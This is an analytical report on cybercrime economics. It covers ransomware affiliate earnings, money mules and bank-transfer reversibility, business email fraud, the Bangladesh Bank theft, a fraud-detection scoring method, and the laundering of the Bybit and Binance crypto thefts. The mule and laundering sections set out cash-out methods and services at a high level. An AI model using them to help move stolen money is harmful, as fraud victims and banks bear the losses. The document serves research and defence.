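The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes that Coveware reports for the second quarter. Those for the third quarter of 2025 come from SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, which reports a payment rate of 23%. The expected ransom per victim in that quarter was about $87,000, less than 25% of the figure for the second quarter of 2026, although a larger share of victims paid. Adding one ransom of $10 million to a sample of only 19 payments raises the mean by about $400,000.

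Using the median instead of the mean lowers the expected ransom in the second quarter of 2026 to $28,500, which leaves the affiliate $22,800. This understates total income but is closer to what an affiliate without a wealthy victim can expect.

If each victim has a 19% chance of paying, an affiliate who attacks three victims a year has a 53% chance of earning nothing, while one who attacks ten has a 12% chance. Operators who take 20% from dozens of affiliates have a much steadier income, which is another advantage of running the service.

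### Most LockBit affiliates earned nothing

Britain's National Crime Agency led the police operation against LockBit and had access to the group's systems. The agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* lists 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 46 never built an attack with the software, 29 built attacks but never negotiated with a victim, and 39 negotiated but appear never to have received a ransom. Up to 114 affiliates, or 59%, therefore earned nothing from LockBit after paying thousands to join.

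The median LockBit affiliate thus earned no ransom, but the mean across all affiliates may have been over $1 million. FinCEN links about $252 million in ransom payments to LockBit between 2022 and 2024. If affiliates kept 80%, they shared about $200 million, or roughly $2.5 million for each of the 80 who may have been paid. These averages are rough because the two sources cover different periods and bank reports omit many payments, especially outside the United States.

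The agency found that affiliates had built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and that at least 2,110 victims had entered some kind of negotiation. Some of the remaining attacks may never have reached a victim. One unusually persistent affiliate, whom LockBit had publicly claimed to have expelled for attacking a children's hospital, built 127 attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms.

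The data leaked in 2025 date from after police had taken over the group's systems. The leaked database listed 75 users, and the administrators had labelled 62 of them "newbie". Recruits could join a lower tier for $777. The joining fees that Castaño and colleagues could see in bitcoin totalled about 0.1 bitcoin, worth roughly $10,000 at the end of May 2025.

Ransoms were also small. The 19 chat addresses that had received money took in 6.77 bitcoin, or about $700,000 at the same price, an average of about $37,000 each. A 20% cut would leave the affiliates about $560,000 to share.

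This is a minimum, since the researchers could not see payments in Monero. The leaked list of the operators' own addresses also suggests that there were other ransoms. Nineteen of those addresses had received money. The researchers could link 16 of them to a chat, and those had received about 0.67 bitcoin. The other three had received about 4.3 bitcoin from unidentified senders. If this was also a 20% cut, the ransoms came to about 21 bitcoin, three times the total in the chats. Even then, LockBit's income over those months would have been a few million dollars, a small fraction of its earlier income.

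### Why victims refuse

Backups are the most direct defence against encryption. In Sophos' survey, about two thirds of the large firms whose data was encrypted used backups to help restore it. Some also paid the ransom, so a backup does not always remove the need for the decryption key. The backup may be too old or incomplete, or too slow to restore while a factory stands idle.

The main reason not to pay after a data theft is that gangs break their promises. The National Crime Agency found that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim had paid, and that some of its decryption tools failed. FinCEN found that some attackers asked for more money after the first payment. The Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp that attackers had made one victim pay eight times. According to The Record, experts also warn that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

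Paying a gang to delete stolen files does not always end the threat of extortion. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Klue reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but another criminal group had obtained samples of it and the names of the affected customers. The South African company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, according to Comparitech. The group later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to demand ransoms from them too.

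When one gang breaks a promise, victims have less reason to trust any other gang's promises. A group that expects to attack for years has some reason to protect its reputation, but 42 of the groups Check Point counted in the third quarter of 2026 had never posted a victim before. Operators also can't guarantee what an affiliate will do with copies of the files after moving to another group. Victims can't tell reliable extortionists from unreliable ones, so they pay both less often, which is a version of the lemon market problem.

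Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit affiliates looked for insurance contracts among the stolen files and told victims that their policies would cover the ransom. Another affiliate quoted the balance on a victim's bank statements. Too high a demand can end the negotiation. In the Ransomnews data, the median was $700,000 for demands that victims rejected and $250,000 for cases in which they paid.

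An insurer also has reasons to refuse to pay. It can compare the ransom with the cost of restoring the systems, and it has seen what happened to other customers who paid. Sanctions add a legal risk. After the UK, the US and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader in May 2024, a victim or insurer who paid the group risked breaking the law.

North Carolina prohibits public bodies from paying ransoms, and the UK government has proposed a similar ban. Such bans could greatly reduce gangs' income, since 72% of the state and local government organisations in Sophos' survey paid, more than in any other sector. Supporters argue that attackers will lose interest in victims who can't pay, but Check Point says gangs choose most victims for being easy to reach, not for their sector. If that is right, gangs may attack public bodies as often as before but earn less from them, and a town without working backups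 would have no way to buy back its records.

Refusing to pay doesn't prevent harm to people whose information is in the stolen files. In the third quarter of 2026, the Berlin state government refused to pay 30 bitcoin to the Rhysida group, which then published more than five terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information. Manchester Airports Group also reportedly refused to pay after a breach exposed data on about 8.7 million customers.

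Gangs have responded to victims refusing to pay by attacking more organizations and putting more pressure on each one. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs now contact victims' employees and customers, while others read the stolen files to make more specific threats. Chainalysis' initial counts show almost no change in total ransom payments between 2024 and 2025, although claimed attacks rose by half, so attackers earned about a third less per claimed attack. Refusal limits gangs' income only if finding new victims is expensive, and so far it hasn't been.

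### WannaCry

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry encrypted more than 200,000 computers around the world and demanded $300 in bitcoin for each, rising to $600. It was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without anyone's help. Few ransomware attacks have used a better method of breaking in. WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier.

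*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage, even though a kill switch stopped it after seven hours. The attackers collected about $140,000, or roughly $1 for every $7,000 of damage and less than $1 for each infected computer.

Almost every step after the break-in went wrong. The worm directed all its victims' payments to the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid. Word soon spread that paying did not bring files back. The attackers also demanded the same amount from everyone, whether the computer stored holiday photos or ran part of a hospital. Silent Ransom's callers need no exploit, but they choose victims who have money and secrets, and they negotiate with each one.

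Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of WannaCry could have caused about $100 billion in damage, a hundred times what it actually caused. If ransoms had grown in proportion, the attackers would have collected about $14 million, roughly a ninth of what FinCEN attributes to Akira over three years.

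## Stolen bank logins and the need for money mules

Ransomware victims pay in a currency whose transfers no bank can reverse. A thief with a stolen bank password has to move money through the banking system, where a bank may cancel the transfer days later. Florêncio and Herley think this explains why thieves sell logins to accounts with large balances so cheaply. They wrote about US consumers about fifteen years ago, and their reasoning from refund rules is dated, but thieves still need a bank account in somebody else's name.

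### Why a password alone is not enough

Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule, protects US consumers when someone makes an electronic transfer from their account without permission. It limits their loss to $50 if they report the theft promptly, and most large banks promise to refund the full amount.

If anyone with a password could make an untraceable, irreversible transfer, customers could defraud their own banks by sending their savings to an account they secretly controlled, reporting a theft and collecting a refund. The bank could not prove the lie or recover the money, and the law would require it to pay. No bank could survive offering such transfers to every customer, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

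Banks allow irreversible payments, but they make them hard to deny afterwards. A customer who wanted a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque had to appear in person, show identification and sign. A cash machine requires the card and PIN, and usually has a camera.

A thief could try to avoid notice by stealing small amounts. Taking $10,000 in transfers of $10 requires 1,000 transfers, and if each has a probability *p* of being noticed, the thief has an even chance of finishing only when:

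*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.5, so p < 0.0007*

It is implausible that fewer than one customer in 1,400 would notice a strange payment. The thief could instead open bank accounts under false names to receive the money. But US banks asked for government identification and a branch visit, and quickly froze accounts that received stolen funds. If each false account survived five transfers, a thief would need one for every five stolen logins.

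All of this is an inference from what banks have reason to do. Florêncio and Herley did not observe transfers, and a bank can make mistakes or accept some losses for the sake of convenience.

### Where the $9,000 comes from

A thief uses a money mule to accept a reversible transfer and send on an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to the mule's account. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 to the thief, signing for the wire in person. When the account holder reports the theft, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule.

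| | Before the bank discovers the theft | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with exactly the amount the mule has lost. The account holder got the stolen money back, but its arrival in the mule's account had helped convince the mule that the job was real. Recruiters typically advertised work-from-home jobs for a "clearing agent" or a "secret shopper", and they told recruits that every payment was urgent.

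The mule can cover the loss only if they have $8,100 of their own. Florêncio and Herley expect most mules to be among the poorest people, so many will not have it. If a mule had $500 in savings, the bank could recover that and the $900 commission, but it would still be owed $7,600 that it may never collect. The thief's money therefore comes from the mule or a bank, and the thief has no reason to care which.

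### The evidence that mules were scarce

Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts that the journalist Brian Krebs had reported:

| Victim | Stolen | Reversed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global Title Services | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Experi-Metal | $1,900,000 | $1,340,000 |
| Hillary Machinery | $801,495 | $600,000 |
| MECA | $217,000 | $147,000 |
| United Way of Massachusetts Bay | $110,000 | All |

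Banks stopped or recovered about $4 million (79%) of the $5 million. All five victims were organisations, and Regulation E covers only consumers, so the cases show that banks of the time could reverse large transfers even where no rule made them refund the customer. They don't test whether refunds imply that transfers are reversible, and five thefts that a journalist heard about are not a representative sample.

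The low prices of bank logins, at most about 5% of the balance, also suggest that most attempts to empty the accounts fail. Symantec, a security company, counted accounts it valued at $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, or 3%. A 2006 article found logins to accounts holding $10 million on offer for $500. If buyers compete until they only break even, and a successful buyer keeps 90% of the balance after paying the mule, a price of 5% implies that about one attempt in 18 succeeds. Buyers have other costs too, so the true rate would be somewhat higher. These are all asking prices, though, so buyers may have paid less or bought nothing.

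The most quoted figure comes from Cisco, which sells network and security equipment. Cisco claimed in its 2010 security report that the ratio of stolen logins to available mule capacity "could be as high as 10,000 to 1". This is an upper guess, and security vendors have a commercial interest in large counts of stolen passwords, which push the ratio up. RSA, another vendor, summed up the same view as "no mules = no cash".

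The supply of stolen passwords is better documented in academic work. Researchers who took over the Torpig botnet found 8,310 bank logins in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most received a single transfer and that each mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. At one transfer per mule, Torpig alone would have needed about 300,000 new mules a year to use every login it stole. Nobody had counted the mules, so the size of the shortage is unknown, but recruitment on that scale seems very unlikely.

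Florêncio and Herley also name banks' fraud detection as a possible bottleneck. Low login prices don't show whether theft is limited by a shortage of mules or by fraud detection, because a password is worth little whether the thief lacks a mule or the bank blocks the transfer. Either way, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce theft at all while thieves already hold far more passwords than they can use.

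### Businesses and email fraud

US businesses don't have the guarantee that consumers have. A business generally bears the loss if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. Experi-Metal had to sue its bank to recover the $560,000 that the bank had not reversed, and won in 2011. Florêncio and Herley thought small firms were better targets than consumers but too few to support a large trade. If thieves robbed 1% of the 1.25 million US firms with 10 to 1,000 employees each year, at $10,000 a time, they would take $125 million.

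Thieves have since found a way to take much more from businesses without a bank password. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into a company's mailbox or imitates one and sends false payment instructions. An employee who believes the message makes the transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints from the public about this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

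That average is nearly 14 times the $9,000 in the mule example, which matters because the number of available mules is limited. At $9,000 each, thieves would need almost 340,000 mules to move $3.05 billion, compared with about 25,000 if they used one account for each complaint. Breaking into a mailbox and waiting for a large invoice moves far more money through each mule than emptying household accounts does.

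A single mule account can receive millions of dollars. In a 2025 case, a pensioner in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, and wired more than $1.3 million to the account it named. When the FBI asked the bank to freeze the account, it learned that other victims had also paid into it. The account's owner was a deceived mule, caught in an overpayment scam and told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because the mule's bank already knew about the fraud, the city's bank was able to recall the wire.

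The FBI's recovery team asks banks to freeze stolen money before anyone moves it on. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases in which thieves had tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, the share frozen was 50%. The cases include bank account takeovers and tech-support scams as well as email fraud, so the 58% is not a success rate for email fraud alone, though it is often quoted as one. The cases are also unusually large, averaging about $298,000. Even if all the frozen money had come from email fraud, it would equal only 22% of the email fraud losses that victims reported. Banks recover some money without the team's help, so the share of email fraud losses recovered could be higher.

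Most victims therefore find out too late or never reach the team. A reversible transfer protects the victim only until the mule moves the money, and a company may not notice a false invoice until the real supplier asks to be paid.

Reported losses from email fraud have barely grown in recent years, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Losses from investment fraud rose by 89% from 2023 to 2025, to $8.65 billion, of which $7.2 billion came from scams involving cryptocurrency. These crimes differ in many ways, including who the victims are, but losses grew faster where criminals could persuade victims to move money out of the banking system themselves, as the reversibility argument would suggest. Few of the reported email fraud losses have been linked to artificial intelligence so far. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports just over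 $30 million in AI-related losses, about 1% of the email fraud total, though few victims can tell how a criminal wrote an email.

### Instant payments and weaker refunds

Instant payments pose the strongest challenge to the original argument. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023, moves money between banks within seconds, and the payments are final. Regulation E still requires a bank to refund a consumer whose money a thief sends this way. Banks therefore offer what Florêncio and Herley thought they could not afford, refunds on payments that they cannot simply reverse.

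Banks manage this by asking for more than a password. They check whether the customer is using a familiar device, send a code to the customer's phone, limit payment amounts and hold back payments that look odd. A code approved on a phone serves roughly the same purpose as a signature at the Western Union counter. Florêncio and Herley's rule still holds in a modified form, in which a payment that nobody can reverse has to be hard for the customer to deny.

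Thieves have responded by getting customers to supply the extra proof. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and warned the public about criminals who pose as bank support staff. US law treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief makes it using a login and code obtained by deceit, but Regulation E usually does not apply if the customer is tricked into making the transfer. In that case, the bank has less reason to keep the payment reversible, and the thief needs no password or intrusion skill.

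Britain has changed that incentive. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most individuals who are tricked into making a domestic instant payment, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the mule's bank now loses money when it overlooks a mule. This kind of guarantee again creates a risk that customers will defraud their own banks, so the rule excludes anyone who takes part in the fraud.

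Refund promises can also protect customers less than they appear to. Florêncio and Herley cite research on Canada, where most major banks promised full reimbursement but required a standard of care that most customers seemed unlikely to meet. A bank that can blame the customer loses little from an irreversible transfer. Where banks can do this, a thief would have more time and fewer obstacles, but would still need an account to receive the money.

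### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 intruders inside the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, gained the equivalent of a login to its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks order transfers from one another, to send the New York Fed 35 false instructions to transfer almost $1 billion from the account. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

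The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million. It blocked the other 30, worth about $850 million, after a misspelled instruction raised suspicion. All 35 used the same stolen access, so the skill of the break-in cannot explain why only five went through.

Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was returned. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, into accounts opened under false names at a single bank branch nine months earlier. The money then moved into casinos, which Philippine anti-money-laundering rules did not cover at the time. By 2025 Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million.

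The thieves and their partners thus kept about $66 million, or 7% of what they had tried to take. Losing most of the money matters less to an intruder who can attempt to steal a billion dollars than to a thief who empties household accounts. The case also shows that thieves can receive stolen money without a willing or deceived account holder if someone at the bank is careless or complicit. A Philippine court convicted the branch's manager of money laundering in 2019.

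The investigation has been slow. BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (August 2026) reported that a Dhaka court had set a new date for the investigators' report, more than ten years after the theft. In November, bdnews24.com reported the hundredth postponement.

### The fraudster's trilemma

In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) generalise from the shortage of places to send stolen money. They argue that an organised group cannot have large scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out all at once, a constraint they call the "fraudster's trilemma". Both work on fraud at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride, delivery and payments company.

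The reason is that the two ends of a fraud have different costs. A group can write a script once and run it on thousands of fake accounts, so each extra account costs less. Each merchant account, bank card or mule on the receiving end needs its own identity check or its own recruitment, and the price may even rise as the group uses up the easy candidates. The relation is simple:

*cost of receiving accounts = (amount stolen ÷ amount each account carries) × cost per account*

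Suppose a mule carries $9,000 and costs $900. Moving $900,000 takes 100 mules and costs $90,000. Moving $9 million takes 1,000 mules and costs $900,000, if the group can find that many at the same price, so the group saves nothing per dollar by growing. It could push the $9 million through the original 100 mules, but each account would then receive $90,000, which a bank is much more likely to notice. He and Loh expect most groups to reuse a few accounts anyway, as the thieves did with the mule's account in the Missouri and Oregon cases.

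They use the prediction to catch fraud. They take a sign that means little by itself, such as a passenger paying with a promotional code or using a tampered phone, and look at who receives the money. If 2% of all payments come from tampered phones but 99% of one shop's 1,000 payments do, the shop is almost certainly part of a fraud. Their score for each recipient is:

*z = (share of payments with the sign − usual share) ÷ √(usual share × (1 − usual share) ÷ number of payments)*

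They first adjust the share for small recipients towards the usual share, so that a driver with two odd passengers does not raise an alarm. The score is a ranking rather than a true probability, because accounts run by one group behave alike. It never rose above about 30 in quiet periods, but exceeded 250 during a fraud with stolen cards.

The first test was a fraud in which thousands of fake passengers used promotional codes to pay colluding drivers for trips that never happened. Only 16% of the users with the warning sign were confirmed fraudsters. When He and Loh flagged only those who had paid high-scoring drivers, the share rose to 91%, and they still caught more than 99% of the known fraudsters. The payments were concentrated on 84 drivers.

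In the other incident, criminals loaded stolen credit cards into Grab accounts and spent the balance at complicit merchants. On one day the method flagged 466 users, all of whom had paid at least one of seven merchants. A police list confirmed only 81 of them, so He and Loh checked a random 20 of the rest and found that Grab had since closed all 20 accounts. They estimate that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudsters. The payments were so concentrated on a few merchants that counting suspicious payments identified the same recipients.

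This is good evidence that two groups concentrated their cash-out, but weaker evidence that groups have to. Both incidents happened at one company, and a group that paid for hundreds of separate receiving accounts would have been harder to find and so less likely to become a test case. He and Loh expect the rule to weaken where thieves can avoid identity checks, for example through lax cryptocurrency exchanges or the automated resale of digital goods. They expect it to apply to stolen bank logins but have not tested it there.

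According to the FBI, a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. An average loss of $76,500, split evenly among 50 accounts, would put about $1,500 in each. Thieves who do this give up the cheap option in the trilemma, unless receiving accounts have become cheap.

### Where receiving accounts come from now

Threatpost's *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud*, published when Florêncio and Herley's paper appeared, described gangs looking for mules on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter. Some recruits knowingly rent out their accounts. Others, like the account holder in the Missouri case, have been scammed themselves, and the thieves pay no commission to a victim who believes that all the money must go back.

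Police have concentrated on the people they can find. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, they identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for every recruiter, and arrested 1,013 people. Arresting a mule removes an account that the bank would probably soon have closed anyway, so catching a recruiter should do much more to reduce the supply of mules. The count covers only the mules whom banks and police noticed, so it cannot show whether the total number is rising.

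Thieves can now also open accounts without a willing account holder. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated documents, photographs and videos to pass identity checks. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive the proceeds of other frauds. Florêncio and Herley assumed that a customer must visit a branch with identification, but many banks now open accounts entirely online.

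If false identities worked reliably, the cost per account in the trilemma would fall as the group grew, because software could produce the thousandth identity as easily as the first. FinCEN's alert shows that some attempts succeed, but not how many fail or how long the accounts last. A large transfer into a new account is suspicious whoever opened it, so a thief may have to keep the account looking ordinary for months first, just as the accounts in Manila sat unused before the Bangladesh Bank money arrived. The price and lifespan of such accounts would be the best evidence of whether mules are still scarce, but neither is publicly known with any confidence.

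## Stealing cryptocurrency and laundering it

A cryptocurrency thief doesn't need a money mule to receive the stolen funds. Anyone who holds the private key (a long secret number) for an address can sign a transfer from that address, and the computers that keep the ledger accept any correctly signed transfer, regardless of who signed it. The transfer is final, and the thief can create a receiving address in seconds without giving a name.

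This lets thieves take far more of the money they go after. The New York Fed paid out only about a tenth of what the Bangladesh Bank thieves tried to take. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges (firms that hold customers' coins and trade them for other coins or ordinary money). They emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the attackers moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes.

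The difficulties come after the theft. Because the ledger is public, an exchange that receives stolen coins can often tell where they came from and refuse to pay out. Tether and Circle, which issue stablecoins (tokens worth a dollar each), can also stop any address from moving those tokens. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could do this. But even thieves who hold only bitcoin must eventually find someone willing to exchange it for ordinary money, so they need a partner, as a bank thief does.

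### A few thefts make up most of the total

Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion in stolen cryptocurrency from January to early December 2025, slightly more than the $3.38 billion for 2024 (The Block, *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*). Global Ledger, another tracing firm, found $4.04 billion stolen in 255 hacks in 2025 (BeInCrypto). *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) gives $8.74 billion for 2026 up to the end of October, and compares the counts of two other trackers, CertiK and DefiLlama.

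| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 to the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $3.41 billion (to early December) | – |
| Global Ledger | $4.04 billion | – |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion | $9.2 billion |
| DefiLlama | $2.72 billion | $8.74 billion |

A single theft made up a large share of the total in both 2025 and 2026. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, which was 44% of Chainalysis' total for that year. Binance's loss is 73% of DefiLlama's total for 2026. Excluding the Binance theft, thieves took $2.38 billion in the first ten months of 2026, about 5% less than in the same months of 2025, although the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325. Excluding each year's largest theft, the average amount stolen per incident fell from about $9.3 million to about $7.3 million. Better counting of small thefts may explain part of that fall.

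North Korean hackers took most of the money in both 2025 and 2026. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Chainalysis attributes at least $2.02 billion of the 2025 total to them, or about 59%. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* estimates that they had taken $7.4 billion in 2026 by 30 October, 85% of everything stolen that year. It counts 100 North Korean incidents since 2017, totalling $12.8 billion, of which the five largest account for $9.1 billion. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each, several times what other thieves usually get.

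The 85% depends heavily on the Binance theft. Without it, TRM's figures imply that North Korea took a little under half of the money stolen in 2026. Tracers also disagree about which thefts to attribute to North Korea. For the first half of 2026, TRM put North Korea's share at 66%, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*, while Global Ledger put it at 45%. For 2024, TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* estimates that North Korea stole about $800 million, counting only attacks that the firm attributes to it with at least moderate confidence, while Chainalysis' figures imply about $1.3 billion.

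North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency by deceiving people who have legitimate control of it, not by breaking the cryptography. Binance says its attackers spent months getting into its systems through compromised software and fake job interviews (*Binance-Hack*, 2026). Bybit required several people to approve each large transfer, so its attackers altered the web page those people used to approve transfers. According to Hacken, a security firm, the signers approved what looked like a routine transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

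### What happened to the Bybit money

The theft took place on 21 February 2025. Researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, and five days later the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) warned that the thieves had already converted some of the money to bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. The thieves lost any chance of secrecy almost at once, but this did them little harm.

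Most of the stolen cryptocurrency was ether, which no issuer could freeze. The thieves swapped it for bitcoin in ten days, mainly through THORChain, a service that exchanges coins between blockchains without requiring an account or identification. They also used eXch, an exchange that asked for no identification and refused Bybit's requests to freeze the money. About $200 million passed through eXch before it shut down.

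| Date | What Bybit, tracers and police reported |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | About $1.46 billion leaves Bybit |
| Early March 2025 | 77% traceable, 20% lost to tracers, 3% frozen |
| 20 March 2025 | 89% traceable, 8% lost to tracers, 3.5% frozen; thieves have turned 86% of the ether into bitcoin |
| August 2025 | More than $1 billion laundered |
| August 2026 | $48.4 million recovered and a further $30.5 million frozen |

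The March figures come from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. By 20 March the thieves held 12,836 bitcoin in 9,117 wallets, about 1.4 each, according to Digital Money Box's *Bybit*. The share of the money that tracers could not follow fell between the two updates, which suggests that some of it was only temporarily untraceable. CryptoNewz's *Bybit CEO* gives an example from the earlier update, $65 million that had passed through a wallet service run by the exchange OKX and could not be traced without information from OKX.

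Being able to trace the stolen money did not help Bybit much. While 89% of it was traceable, the thieves kept moving it through mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide whose are whose. They then turned to peer-to-peer sellers, individuals who buy and sell coins directly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) reports that Elliptic, a tracing firm, estimates the thieves laundered more than $1 billion within six months. Exchanges rarely got the chance to intervene, and one early success froze about $150,000, or one dollar in every 10,000 stolen.

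Bybit offered rewards to people who helped freeze the money and had paid out $2.18 million by early March. In August 2026, a year and a half after the theft, it announced the recovered and frozen amounts in a statement carried by AAP. Together they come to about 5% of the stolen money.

Nobody outside North Korea knows how much of the other 95% it has spent. In these estimates, "laundered" means that the thieves passed coins through services or brokers that hide their origin, but not necessarily that anyone received dollars for them. Some of the bitcoin may still be in a wallet. Global Ledger found that nearly half of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 was still unspent when it checked.

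Stolen coins can lose or gain value while a thief waits to launder them. Ether fell by 26.7% in the month after the Bybit theft, according to Frances, so a thief who held ether throughout would have lost more than most launderers charge.

### Why issuers stopped more of the Binance money

Tether froze about $971 million of the money stolen from Binance 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. By the next day, issuers and the council that oversees Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, had frozen nearly $2.7 billion. The total later reached about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the theft. In the Bybit theft, 3.5% of the money was frozen at the end of the first month.

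The main difference was that much of what Binance lost was stablecoins, while Bybit lost ether. On 30 October the Binance attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. No issuer could block these coins.

An attacker who swapped the stablecoins sooner might have kept more. Global Ledger found that thieves now begin moving money within seconds of a theft, so 37 minutes is a long time. But the attacker would have needed buyers for $1.8 billion of stablecoins in that time, and selling so much so fast would have pushed the price down. Speed probably helps more in a $5 million theft than in a $5 billion one.

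Freezing stolen tokens keeps the thief from using them but doesn't return them to the victim. In November the US Department of Justice asked a court to order the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion of the frozen Circle tokens, according to its *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Circle can block the tokens but has no technical means of moving them. It has agreed to issue replacements to the US government once a court orders the forfeiture, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion*.

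Other issuers can move frozen tokens themselves. On 1 December an administrator of USD1, a smaller stablecoin, transferred $27.8 million of the stolen funds out of a frozen address, according to Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves*, which had no confirmation that Binance received it. Binance had also obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, because some firms return frozen funds only when a court orders them to, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). None of this affects the thieves' income, because frozen tokens are already worthless to them.

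### Who launders the money, and what they charge

The launderers usually start by swapping coins that someone can freeze for coins that nobody can, then hide the trail and sell the coins for ordinary money. Each stage has its own suppliers and prices, and the early stages are cheap.

Howcroft reported on 26 November in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through THORChain. TRM Labs estimated that the service earned at most $1 million in fees from this, which is less than 0.2% of the amount, although the $600 million may count some money more than once. The FBI had published the attackers' addresses and asked THORChain's operators to block them. THORChain says that it does not censor transactions, and one of its founders said that criminals would exchange coins somewhere else if it closed.

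Thieves also pay the ledger's transaction fees, which are higher for priority. CryptoSlate's *Crypto criminals now pay 14x higher fees to evade detection, Chainalysis reports* (2025) puts their fees at about 14 times the normal level. The fee does not generally depend on the amount sent, so if it is normally a dollar or two, a thief would pay about $14 to $28 to move $1 million.

The Binance launderers used coinjoins, which combine many people's bitcoin in one transaction so that an observer can't match the coins going in with those coming out. By late November, Elliptic had traced $342 million of the stolen funds into coinjoins. A person using the pseudonym Kruw coordinated most of this mixing. Unlike a swap service, coinjoins have limited capacity because they hide stolen coins only among other people's coins. If stolen money fills most of the pool, tracers can treat everything that comes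 out as suspect.

The most expensive stage is the last, when launderers need a broker who will take suspect coins and deliver ordinary money, often in a different country. Chainalysis describes Chinese-language services that sell coins known to come from thefts and scams at 10% to 20% below the market price. If the thief bears the whole discount, this stage costs perhaps a hundred times what THORChain earned per dollar. The discounts are advertised rates, and a customer as large as North Korea may get better terms, or worse ones if few brokers are willing to deal with it.

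These brokers belong to a large industry. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that launderers handled more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. Those networks had grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. TRM Labs, in a report quoted by the Senate Banking Committee, estimates that such networks processed over $100 billion. Tracing errors alone can't explain the gap between the two estimates for Chinese-language networks, so the firms are probably counting different services, and the same money may pass through several of them.

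By Chainalysis' lower estimate, the Chinese-language networks handled about $44 million a day. At that rate, they would need about 80 days to process the roughly $3.5 billion that the Binance thieves kept from being frozen if they took no other work, and more than two years if they could spare only a tenth of their capacity. By TRM's estimate, they would need about two weeks at full capacity. These calculations assume that capacity stays the same, but the growth in wallets suggests that launderers expand when there is more to launder.

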